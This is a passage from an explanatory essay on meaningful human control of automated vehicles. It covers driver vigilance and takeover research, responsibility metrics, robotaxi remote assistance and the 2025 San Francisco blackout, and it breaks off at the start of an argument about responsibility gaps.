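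Lane centring can illustrate each of these. The driver may expect the software to make a steering correction when it has reached its limits, so neither makes it. The software may steer towards the middle of the lane just as she swerves around a fallen branch. It may return the steering to her halfway through a bend. Or it may keep steering after she expects it to stop. Under Regulation 171, braking overrides the control of speed but need not end the steering support, so a driver who believes she has switched everything off may feel the wheel resist her. A search for faulty parts would miss all these cases because no component has failed.

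Monkhouse's analysis of automated lane keeping covers the choice of path and speed and the transfer of control. She did the case studies of driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation alone, and worked with engineers from Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, on a highly automated vehicle. She calls the method a proof of concept that engineers still need to try in ordinary product development. Until others have applied the method independently, it remains uncertain whether different teams would find the same hazards in the same car.

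## Can a person who supervises the software really control it?

Driver assistance depends on the supervising driver to catch its mistakes. The override rules give her the authority to correct them, but her ability to do so depends on how attentive she is, how well she understands what the car is doing and how much time she has to act. Attention and understanding both tend to decline as the software improves, so supervision may be weakest in the cars that seem most reliable.

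### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, with industrial plants and aircraft in mind. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave those same people the parts they don't know how to program, and also expect them to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that skills fade without practice, yet automation tends to fail in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal work. She also cited experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

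A driver who uses lane centring on a motorway for two hours may see the software make no mistakes, and so become worse at detecting them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) connects Bainbridge's argument with later work on mental underload, the idea that an undemanding task reduces the attention a person has available. If that idea is right, telling the driver to concentrate may not help much.

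She may also lose situation awareness, her knowledge of what is around the car and what is likely to happen next. A driver keeps this knowledge up to date while steering because she needs it, but if she only watches, she can look straight ahead without noticing that a motorcyclist has entered her blind spot.

Rare failures would cause trouble even for a driver who never tired. She faces the same trade-off between missed dangers and needless interventions as the engineers of an automatic brake. According to signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from background noise, she should intervene when what she sees is at least β times as likely during a failure as during normal operation, where

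β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C / M).

p is the probability that the software is failing at a given moment, C is the harm from a needless correction, and M is the harm from missing a failure. Suppose missing a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless correction. If the software fails in one moment out of 10,000, β is about 10. If months of faultless driving persuade her that it fails in only one out of a million, β rises to about 1,000, and she will wait for much stronger evidence before she touches the wheel. The brake's engineers can estimate p from test data, but she has only her own experience. Waiting is reasonable given what she believes, but it uses up time she may need to correct a failure.

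Improving the software can therefore leave a supervised car no safer. In a hypothetical example, the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and drivers miss 2% of them, which causes two crashes. An improved version makes 10 mistakes over the same distance, but drivers trust it more and miss 20%, which again causes two crashes. The case for supervision depends heavily on how steeply the share of mistakes that real drivers miss rises as the software improves, and experiments in which failures are frequent cannot measure this.

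### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Most takeover experiments concern Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road until she receives a takeover request. Researchers measure takeover time, from the request to her response, and takeover quality, which is how well she then steers and controls her speed. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise the older evidence, mostly from simulators, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, takeover times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the driver had no handheld device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. A 2021 review of 36 simulator experiments linked urgency, the driver's other activities and the complexity of the scene to both takeover time and quality.

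These results make takeover time a doubtful measure of control. Urgency probably shortens it because the driver has no choice, and she may take the wheel before she understands the scene. Research on real roads supports this. Drivers there responded faster than in simulators, and faster still after several rides, but a 2024 study found that their visual attention to the road ahead could take at least 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that UN rules now allow for automated lane keeping, a car covers about 540 m in that time. Another on-road study, from 2025, found that drivers lost track of what the car was still doing for them after the transition from Level 3, a problem known as mode confusion.

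Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran an experiment in Dutch traffic jams in November 2024 with eight professional assessors from the national licensing authority. Each assessor sat in the back of a car at a mock steering wheel and watched a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in front imitated automated lane keeping. The sessions averaged about 73 minutes. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and they took over another 43 times without a request. They kept checking their mirrors and the neighbouring lanes, and several explained that they needed to know where they could move before taking control. Bazilinskyy and colleagues concluded that safe use of a Level 3 function requires active monitoring, which blurs the line between Levels 2 and 3.

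The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that experts can stay attentive for an hour or more under favourable conditions. The researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system, and asked them to describe aloud what they noticed. A takeover request came about every seven minutes. An ordinary driver alone on a quiet motorway has nobody to talk to and very few events to keep her alert. The study still gives licensing authorities a useful picture of good supervision.

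A supervising driver often gets no takeover request, because software that has failed to detect a motorcyclist cannot warn her about him. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied such silent failures with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited at Delft University of Technology. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and steered a simulated car along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles against oncoming traffic. In every automated trial, the software steered the car towards a motorcyclist, and the car would have hit him if the driver had done nothing.

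The drivers completed four trials with shared control of the steering and four with traded control. In the traded mode, the software gave up the steering as soon as the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 newton metres, and gradually resumed steering once the torque had stayed below that value for a second. Drivers responded sooner in the shared mode, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest steering effort was 0.57 standard deviations lower. These results favour keeping the driver involved in steering, although the researchers detected the start of the driver's response differently in the two modes, which may explain some of the difference in reaction time.

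Drivers also kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist in the shared mode, by 0.35 standard deviations (p = 0.03), but this result is less certain. George and colleagues count it as confirmed at the usual 5% level. Suryana's dissertation reports the same experiment with a stricter threshold, to allow for the number of hypotheses tested, and the difference does not meet it.

Like the Dutch assessors, these drivers expected trouble. The researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions, and it did something dangerous in every trial, each about 100 seconds long. The experiment can help designers choose a steering mode for an alert driver, but it provides little evidence about how a driver would react to her first failure after six months. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, partly because the participants were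 so similar.

### How much does the person contribute?

Supervision could also fail if the driver approves or tolerates almost everything the software does. She would then have the final say over each decision but little influence on the pattern of decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to quantify that influence.

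Their model uses entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that we can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. The human share of responsibility for an outcome Z is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The variables Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty left in the outcome once we know all of these, and the denominator is the outcome's total uncertainty. The share is 0 if the automation's variables fully determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them. Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" here to mean a person's causal contribution, which is only one of the things that blame may depend on.

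With two possible actions and a person who has the final say, the formula simplifies to

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X),

where X is the person's action and Y is the software's recommendation. Suppose that the software recommends overtaking half the time and waiting half the time, and that the driver follows either recommendation in 90% of cases. She then also overtakes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

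−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

and her share is 0.47. If she follows it 99% of the time, her share falls to 0.08, even though every manoeuvre still needs her approval.

Douer and Meyer predicted such shares by assuming a rational person who knows how good the automation is and combines its advice with her own observations. They applied the model to a weapon system that recommends targets to a person. Her share fell below 20% when the automation was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The share rose again when she and the designers disagreed strongly about how bad each type of error was, because she then had reason to distrust the advice.

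In this model it makes no difference whether the system waits for the person's approval or acts unless she objects, because the same judgements lead to the same outcomes. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that they leave out time, which is a serious omission for cars. If a driver is slow to respond when the system proposes overtaking a cyclist, a system that needs her approval keeps the car behind the cyclist, but one that acts unless she objects has already moved it into the other lane.

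The share is also an average over all cases, so it gives little weight to rare interventions. A driver might accept 999 out of 1,000 manoeuvres and stop the one that would have killed somebody. Her share would be about 0.01, though most people would say that she did what a supervisor should do. An older model, which Douer and Meyer discuss, scores a single event instead. It gives a person a responsibility of 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. The driver's veto was decisive without any changes, so N is 0 and her score is 1. Douer and Meyer prefer the average because designers need a forecast, and the older model applies only to known events. An average share seems too coarse to measure the power to intervene in single decisions unless someone also counts the dangerous cases separately.

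### The coin-tossing driver

A more basic objection is that the share the model assigns to a driver has little to do with control as most people understand it, which involves keeping events on an intended course. A driver who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, since the software's variables would give no information about what she did. A driver who always did the opposite of what the software recommended would have a share of 0.

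The best reply is that the share measures how much influence a person has, not whether she uses it well. Douer and Meyer assume only that meaningful control requires some causal influence, so a high share may not be enough. We can check whether her influence is useful by comparing her actual share with the one the model predicts for a rational person of her ability, and by comparing the joint result with what the software would achieve alone. If the software is any good, the coin-tosser fails both comparisons.

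*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that made these comparisons. In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green signal showed a classification system's judgment of the item. Students earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They judged 100 items with each of two systems, the first 50 mainly for practice.

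The researchers varied how well the students could judge by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Working alone, a weak judge, human or machine, would be right about 69% of the time, and an accurate one about 87%. In the second experiment, 30 students with weak ability used two accurate systems. One weighted the two types of error in the same way as the students' payoffs, while the other raised the alarm far more readily. After working with each system, the students answered questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

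| Person | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

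The predictions put the conditions in nearly the right order, and the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But a correlation can be that high even when some predictions are badly off, and weak judges with an accurate system took nearly four times the predicted share. These students also did worse with the system's help than the system did alone, scoring 2.0 against 2.3 on a scale of how well a judge separates good items from defective ones. They would have earned more points by obeying the signal every time.

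This result is the best practical answer to the coin-tossing objection. The comparison showed that the students' extra influence was a mistake. The result also counts against requiring a minimum human share, because a driver could meet the requirement by interfering. The last row shows a better reason for a high share. That system's warnings reflected priorities the students did not have, so they were right to rely on it less, as a driver would be with a car that brakes for every shadow.

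The experiments are much less informative about vigilance. Students saw each item for 30 seconds, 40% of the items were defective, and students learned immediately whether they had been right. A driver supervising a car may have one second to decide, may go months without a failure, and may never find out that a correction was unnecessary.

### Do people feel responsible while the software drives?

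The students' sense of responsibility closely followed their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the conditions. But in Douer and Meyer's analysis of these ratings, the students' opinion of the system mattered more than their actual contribution. If the same holds in cars, advertising that praises the software could make drivers feel less responsible even before it changes how they drive.

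In the Delft simulator, drivers rated their experience from 1 to 10 after each trial. They reported less control in the traded mode than in the shared mode (estimated difference −1.03, p < 0.001). They also reported feeling slightly less responsible, but this difference could easily be chance (−0.28, p = 0.21). These results are too weak to show that people still feel responsible when they feel less in control, a finding that would be good news for supervision. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The single question about feeling responsible also did not separate duty, blame and having caused something. According to Suryana, the researchers had told participants to retain responsibility for safety, so the ratings may partly reflect the instructions.

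Drivers' feeling of control is also a questionable guide. The researchers expected drivers to feel more in control when they reacted quickly to the failure, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. They had planned to test this relation, but the result would not pass the dissertation's stricter threshold and may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat drivers' confidence as evidence that they can intervene.

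Suryana also analysed interviews with people in the United States and Canada who used Tesla's Autopilot or FSD Beta, an earlier name for the company's supervised driving software for ordinary streets. Other researchers had recruited the drivers online and interviewed them for a different purpose. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the steering wheel, and 13 said they kept one hand on it. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on the sensor that checks for a driver. In 26 interviews, drivers said their alertness depended on which function they were using, and they were generally more relaxed with Autopilot on motorways than with FSD Beta in towns. A few instead reported that when they didn't have to steer, they checked the mirrors more and noticed more of the traffic.

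Nineteen drivers accepted that they had to stay in control and were responsible for what the car did, and one said he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Yet some who knew the rules admitted to tricking the sensor or letting their attention drift on familiar roads. Suryana concludes that moral responsibility alone cannot keep drivers vigilant, and that Tesla's systems did not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control.

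One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation goes further, holding that a person will go on feeling responsible during automated driving only if she continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews lend this some support, since drivers were more watchful where they expected the software to err. But this evidence is mostly about alertness rather than felt responsibility, and several relaxed drivers said that a crash would be their fault. "Only" is also a strong word for a finding from interviews. If the proposition is true, driver assistance would have to constantly remind drivers of danger to keep them feeling responsible, and it would lose much of its appeal as a comfort feature.

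### Better supervisors, or no supervisors

Researchers and designers draw two conclusions from this evidence. The first is that supervision should be made to work better, starting with driver monitoring. A torque sensor in the steering column detects a hand on the wheel, but it is easy to fool. A camera can track the driver's eyes and eyelids, and the car can escalate from a reminder to a stop if the driver does not respond. Suryana's dissertation recommends several layers of checks, with stricter reminders on motorways than in towns, because drivers relax most where the software seems most reliable. It also proposes training drivers in scenarios where uneventful journeys go wrong. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that licensing authorities assess how well drivers anticipate conflicts and manage the system, as well as how they respond to takeover requests.

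These measures are comparatively cheap and could probably remove some of the worst behaviour, such as long periods with a phone. But a camera can detect more easily that the driver is looking at the road than that she has understood what she sees. If the system allows her to glance away for five seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers 180 m before the first reminder. Trained skills also fade without practice, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because people would so rarely have to act. Airlines pay for pilots to return to the simulator regularly, but private drivers have no comparable obligation, and many would resent one.

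Douer and Meyer argue that once automation clearly surpasses people at a task, designers should stop relying on human supervision and either let the software work alone or limit the automation. They warn that pairing ever better software with a human supervisor may keep people in that role merely to satisfy a regulation, and expose them to liability for outcomes they hardly influenced.

For cars, the first option means software that can reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. The second leaves the driving to the person and has the software step in only in an emergency, as automatic braking does. This second option deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it gives the tedious job of watching to software, which does not get tired. Under either option, the driver gives up only the job of constantly supervising software that steers for her. Engineers and regulators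 can still set limits, revise the rules and review decisions.

It would be reckless, though, to remove the supervisor from driver assistance that still needs her. Many such functions make mistakes that drivers correct every day, and an imperfect safeguard is better than none. The choice depends on three quantities: the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes per million kilometres (f), the fraction of them that drivers miss (m), and the number of crashes the same drivers would have per million kilometres if they drove themselves with emergency braking (c). If every missed mistake led to a crash and other crashes were negligible, supervised automation would be safer when

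f × m < c.

If f is 10 and c is 1, drivers must catch more than 90% of the mistakes. If f falls to 2, they need to catch just over half, but they will have a fifth as many chances to practise. Better monitoring and training are worth pursuing if they keep m, the share of mistakes that drivers miss, low as f falls. If m rises about as fast as f falls, improving the software further will add little safety until it can drive without a supervisor.

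To measure m, researchers could randomly assign ordinary drivers to different kinds of monitoring and training, let them use the same software for months, and then stage one unannounced failure on a test track or in a convincing simulator. Each driver can supply only one result, because a second failure would no longer surprise her. If drivers caught only 90% of failures, the chance that 29 drivers would all succeed is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Twenty-nine successes out of 29 would be fair evidence of a catch rate above 90%. The same confidence in a rate above 99% would take 299 successes out of 299. Repeating the test after one month, six months and two years would show whether m rises as failures become rarer. Until manufacturers can produce such figures, they should not assume in their safety calculations that drivers will supervise reliable software as well as they supervise software that often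 goes wrong.

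## Who decides in a vehicle without a driver?

In a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, the tasks of a supervising driver pass to the software, the fleet operator and remote workers who may be on another continent. The remote workers serve many cars at once, so their control over any one car depends on whether they can attend to it in time.

### One trip, five parties

A man orders a robotaxi home from work. He chooses the destination, and the software chooses the lane and the speed. Halfway there, a delivery lorry blocks the road and the car stops behind it. A remote assistant checks the camera images and suggests a path around the lorry, and the software follows it once oncoming traffic has cleared. Two streets later, a firefighter is turning traffic away from a burning building. If the car does not respond to his gestures, he has to phone the fleet operator. Before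 the trip, the operator decided which streets the car may use and how many assistants would be on duty. It can also suspend the service across the city.

| Party | What it decides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | the destination, and whether to end the trip early | the service area and the options in the app |
| Vehicle software | path, speed, when to request help, whether to follow advice | the rules and training its developers gave it |
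| Remote assistant | the answer to a request | the cases the software refers and the commands the tools allow |
| Fleet operator | streets, hours, staffing, suspension of the service | its permits, and the software it runs |
| Police or fire crew | where traffic may go at an emergency | whether the instruction reaches the car |

The firefighter probably has the strongest legal authority over where the car may go, but he has the weakest technical means of moving it.

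### How a vehicle asks for help

In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), answered US senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. They were writing to a critic and withheld many details as trade secrets, but their letters describe much the same procedure.

When the software classifies a situation as ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request. The vehicle may keep driving or stop while it waits, depending on the situation. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, the system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. At Motional, the vehicle also sends a proposed plan, and the assistant may approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded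 pick-up area. The software checks the answer against the vehicle's current surroundings before acting on it. The assistant then returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different vehicle.

Waymo's assistants do not watch a car continuously the way a supervising driver must. According to Waymo's letter, they answer the software's requests within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of those requests before anyone replies.

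All seven companies say their software can refuse unsafe advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But another Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report says a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American traffic rules may have contributed, but offers no evidence for either.

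The case shows a limit of the refusal mechanism. Software can check a suggested path for cyclists because its sensors detect them, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question that it sent because it was uncertain. If it cannot tell whether a bus is loading children and the assistant says that it isn't, the software has little basis for refusing.

If the connection fails, the software has to control the vehicle without outside guidance. Waymo's cars can continue to a suitable place and pull over, Aurora's trucks can leave the motorway, and Motional's vehicles come to a controlled stop. Markey's office objects that these plans assume a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the guidance it has just requested. A stop that is safe for the passenger may still endanger other people, for instance if an ambulance is behind the car.

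The companies insist that their assistants only give advice. That is accurate if the car would eventually proceed without an answer. But if the car waits until someone replies, the assistant decides whether it moves.

### Remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes, so a delay in the connection is much more dangerous than when a car is standing behind a lorry, waiting for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving unsafe. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 m in that time, before the remote driver has begun to react.

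This weakens one of the senator's criticisms of Waymo. Messages between its vehicles and its remote centres take a median of 150 milliseconds one way when the centre is in America and 250 milliseconds when it is abroad. The extra tenth of a second should matter far less to someone advising a stationary car than it could to someone steering a moving one, provided the software checks the scene again before it acts.

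Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its remote staff may drive a vehicle directly. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and cannot go faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position when other commands have failed. Those commands include nudging the car a short distance forwards or backwards, rebooting its systems and changing its destination.

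Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But it has built a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a car stopped on a fast road to roll forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training. Although the person using the tool has no steering wheel, this seems closer to driving than to giving advice.

### Technical supervision in Germany

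German law formally defines the remote worker's role. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas to have a "technical supervision", a natural person who must be able to approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle. This person doesn't have to watch every trip continuously.

Suppose the robotaxi behind the lorry is in Hamburg and could pass only by crossing a solid line. Because it would have to break a traffic rule to continue, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge them. She approves one if the data allow her to assess it and it would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must still check any manoeuvre she specifies and reject it if it would put people at risk.

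The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time, and must do so immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The vehicle then puts itself into a minimal risk condition. Whenever it does so, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take the steps road safety requires. She must also evaluate the vehicle's reports on its own status. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely on its own.

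This arrangement resembles the American companies' procedure, but a German supervisor has legal duties, and neglecting them has consequences for liability. A separate ordinance of July 2025 governs remote driving. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), manufacturers had not introduced Level 4 systems in significant numbers by May 2026. Germany therefore has little experience, and less than San Francisco, of what happens when many vehicles need their supervisors at once.

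### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The blackout also produced a surge of confirmation requests, and by the evening the assistants could not keep up, so some cars waited at junctions until they received an answer.

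Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Each lasted at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts treated the number of stoppages as the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

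The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's executives almost immediately when he contacted them himself, so for a while the city had more control over the cars through a personal contact than through the official hotline.

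Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to their depots in groups. Its roadside staff or tow trucks recovered 62 vehicles, and emergency crews had to move two more.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, and suggested that robotaxis are a risk when they lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo instead blamed the failure on the backlog of requests. Lost connections may have made the failure worse, but extra network capacity would not have cleared the requests waiting for staff to answer them.

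Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems mostly right, but software and management are hard to separate here, because the software followed a rule that had suited a small fleet and that the company had not changed in time. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said after the event that it was adapting them to its present scale.

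Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An assistant may be unable to get one car moving until a colleague has moved the car in front. Someone has to decide the order in which to free them, but nobody has that task if the system treats each request as independent.

The city could do little about any of this beforehand, because California regulates robotaxis at state level. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave fleet operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law also provides for instructions that keep vehicles out of an emergency area. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but the company's representative would not commit to it there.

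A direct digital instruction would probably be more useful than a faster phone line. A deputy chief of the fire department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle even when firefighters reach them. An answer within 30 seconds ensures that someone hears the instruction, but that person may be unable to carry it out.

### How many assistants are enough?

The average number of busy assistants is

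A = N × r × t,

where N is the number of vehicles, r is the number of requests that each sends per hour, and t is the length of a request in hours. If 1,000 vehicles each ask once an hour for one minute, A is 1,000 × 1 × 1/60, or about 17. If requests become ten times as frequent, the fleet needs about 167.

Even on a normal day, 17 assistants are too few, because requests arrive irregularly and idle time in a quiet minute cannot be saved for a busy one. Vehicles would wait 2.7 minutes on average with 17 assistants, under the usual queueing theory assumptions that requests arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute. With 20 assistants, the average wait falls to about six seconds. A small reserve is enough as long as the vehicles get into difficulty independently of one another.

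In a blackout, all the vehicles run into the same difficulty at once. Suppose 20 assistants can together answer 20 requests a minute, and each of 1,000 vehicles needs help after six minutes of driving. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once about 120 vehicles are driving, 20 are receiving help and 860 are waiting. Each stop then lasts about 43 minutes, even though every assistant works without a break.

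The fleet operator could park those 860 vehicles at the start. The 20 assistants would then have time for the remaining 140, of which about 120 would be driving at any moment, as many as before. Parking most of the fleet would barely reduce the number of trips and would keep hundreds of cars out of the junctions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer vehicles available if necessary. Waymo also suspended its service in San Francisco, but only after the backlog had formed. It said it had waited so that passengers could reach their destinations.

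As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). About half of them worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. If every request took one minute and any assistant could answer it, the 70 assistants could handle at most 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. The real capacity is lower because each assistant may answer only certain types of request, and because the 70 include the American team that deals with collisions and the police.

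Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies declined to disclose. Waymo's other figures give an upper bound on the help available per trip. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the fleet makes more than 400,000 trips. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would spend less than 1.8 minutes on each trip on average. This supports Waymo's claim that people do not drive its cars remotely. But a weekly average hides short local surges in requests, the kind that caused the trouble.

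At the hearing, a city supervisor asked how San Francisco could rely on workers in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. He was probably right, since the distance adds a fraction of a second and the cars were stopped for minutes. The number of assistants matters more, and Waymo's representatives could not say how many the company had added to handle surges. The senator's office has announced a bill that would set standards for the location, connection delay and qualifications of remote staff and require reporting, but the bill's summary includes no minimum capacity.

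A formal right to decide means little without the capacity to use it. A German supervisor may have the legal power to approve a manoeuvre, and an American assistant may have a button for it, but neither decides anything for a car that is 600th in the queue. Until someone reaches it, the car follows the default its designers chose, so the designers have made the decision. In San Francisco, the default was to wait. If the designers had instead let the car cross unless someone objected, it would have driven on without any human check.

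Fleet operators can also reduce the number of requests. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queues, but it also removes some human checks, and the company has not published how often those checks prevented a mistake. Waymo said that its cars made the 7,000 crossings during the blackout without incident, but assistants had confirmed some of them. Even if all 7,000 had been unassisted, the true incident rate could still be about one in 2,300. Tests of remote support would need to cover both the queues and the decisions that cars now make without human confirmation.

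### Where the decision moves

Waymo's update moved a decision about dark junctions from assistants to software, and so to the engineers who wrote the update. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (Salvini and colleagues, 2023) calls the place where a decision happens its "locale" and uses three case studies to examine how automation shifts it.

One of the researchers spent five months with a team that was introducing software to prevent falls among older people in England. The software searched social workers' notes for signs of risk and estimated who was likely to have a fall risk recorded in the next nine months. Call-centre staff then phoned people who scored above a threshold and offered help, such as exercise classes or a home safety check.

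Team members often reminded one another that a person, not the software, decided what care someone received, and did so during the phone call. That was true of the last step, but one practitioner argued that passing the list to the call centre was already a decision, and the threshold had settled who was on it. The team's proposals for human review focused on removing people who should not be on the list. Nobody would check the thousands with low scores, some of whom were also likely to fall.

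Remote assistants, like the call-centre staff, judge only the cases that the software sends them. They never see a junction that it crosses with misplaced confidence. A company could truthfully say that a person answers every request, even though its engineers set the threshold that determines how many requests there are. To learn about the other cases, someone has to inspect a sample of trips on which the software sent no request.

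The second case study is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines that made the aircraft more likely to stall in some conditions, so it added software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the software relied on one. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had not told the pilots it existed. Engineers did not classify its failure as critical because they assumed the pilots would correct it.

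Boeing's designers had taken over part of the decision to push the nose down, while the pilots remained responsible for correcting a mistake. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once and cannot overpower the pilot's control column. A remote assistant depends even more on design than those pilots did, because she sees only what the vehicle transmits. If a company assumes in its safety analysis that she will catch an error, it also has to show that the images will reveal the error and that she will be free to look at them.

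In their third case, Salvini and colleagues examine driver monitoring, in which software decides whether the human is fit to supervise other software. Private drivers have a reason to deceive the monitoring software, because they bought the automation to make driving easier, and no manager is there to stop them.

Fleet operators have an advantage here because they can train and supervise their remote staff. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months, Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. These measures address inattention and poor training, but they also give the operator control over its remote staff's working conditions, including how many requests they must answer in an hour and how long they may spend on each.

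## Can people be responsible for a decision that none of them made?

Suppose a robotaxi crosses a dark junction and hits a cyclist. The passenger chose only the destination. The software sent no request for help, so no remote assistant saw the junction. The engineers who trained the software never considered this junction, and the manager who approved its release had seen good test results. All of them contributed to the crossing, but none of them decided on it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no one seems to meet the usual conditions of moral responsibility for a harm.

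Moral responsibility here means that it would be fair to blame someone or demand an answer from them. It differs from legal liability, which a legislature can assign to a company that did nothing wrong, and from the feeling of responsibility that drivers reported in the Delft simulator.

### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in 2004 for machines that learn from their surroundings. Robert Sparrow made a similar case in 2007 about autonomous weapons. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and concluded that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

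1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
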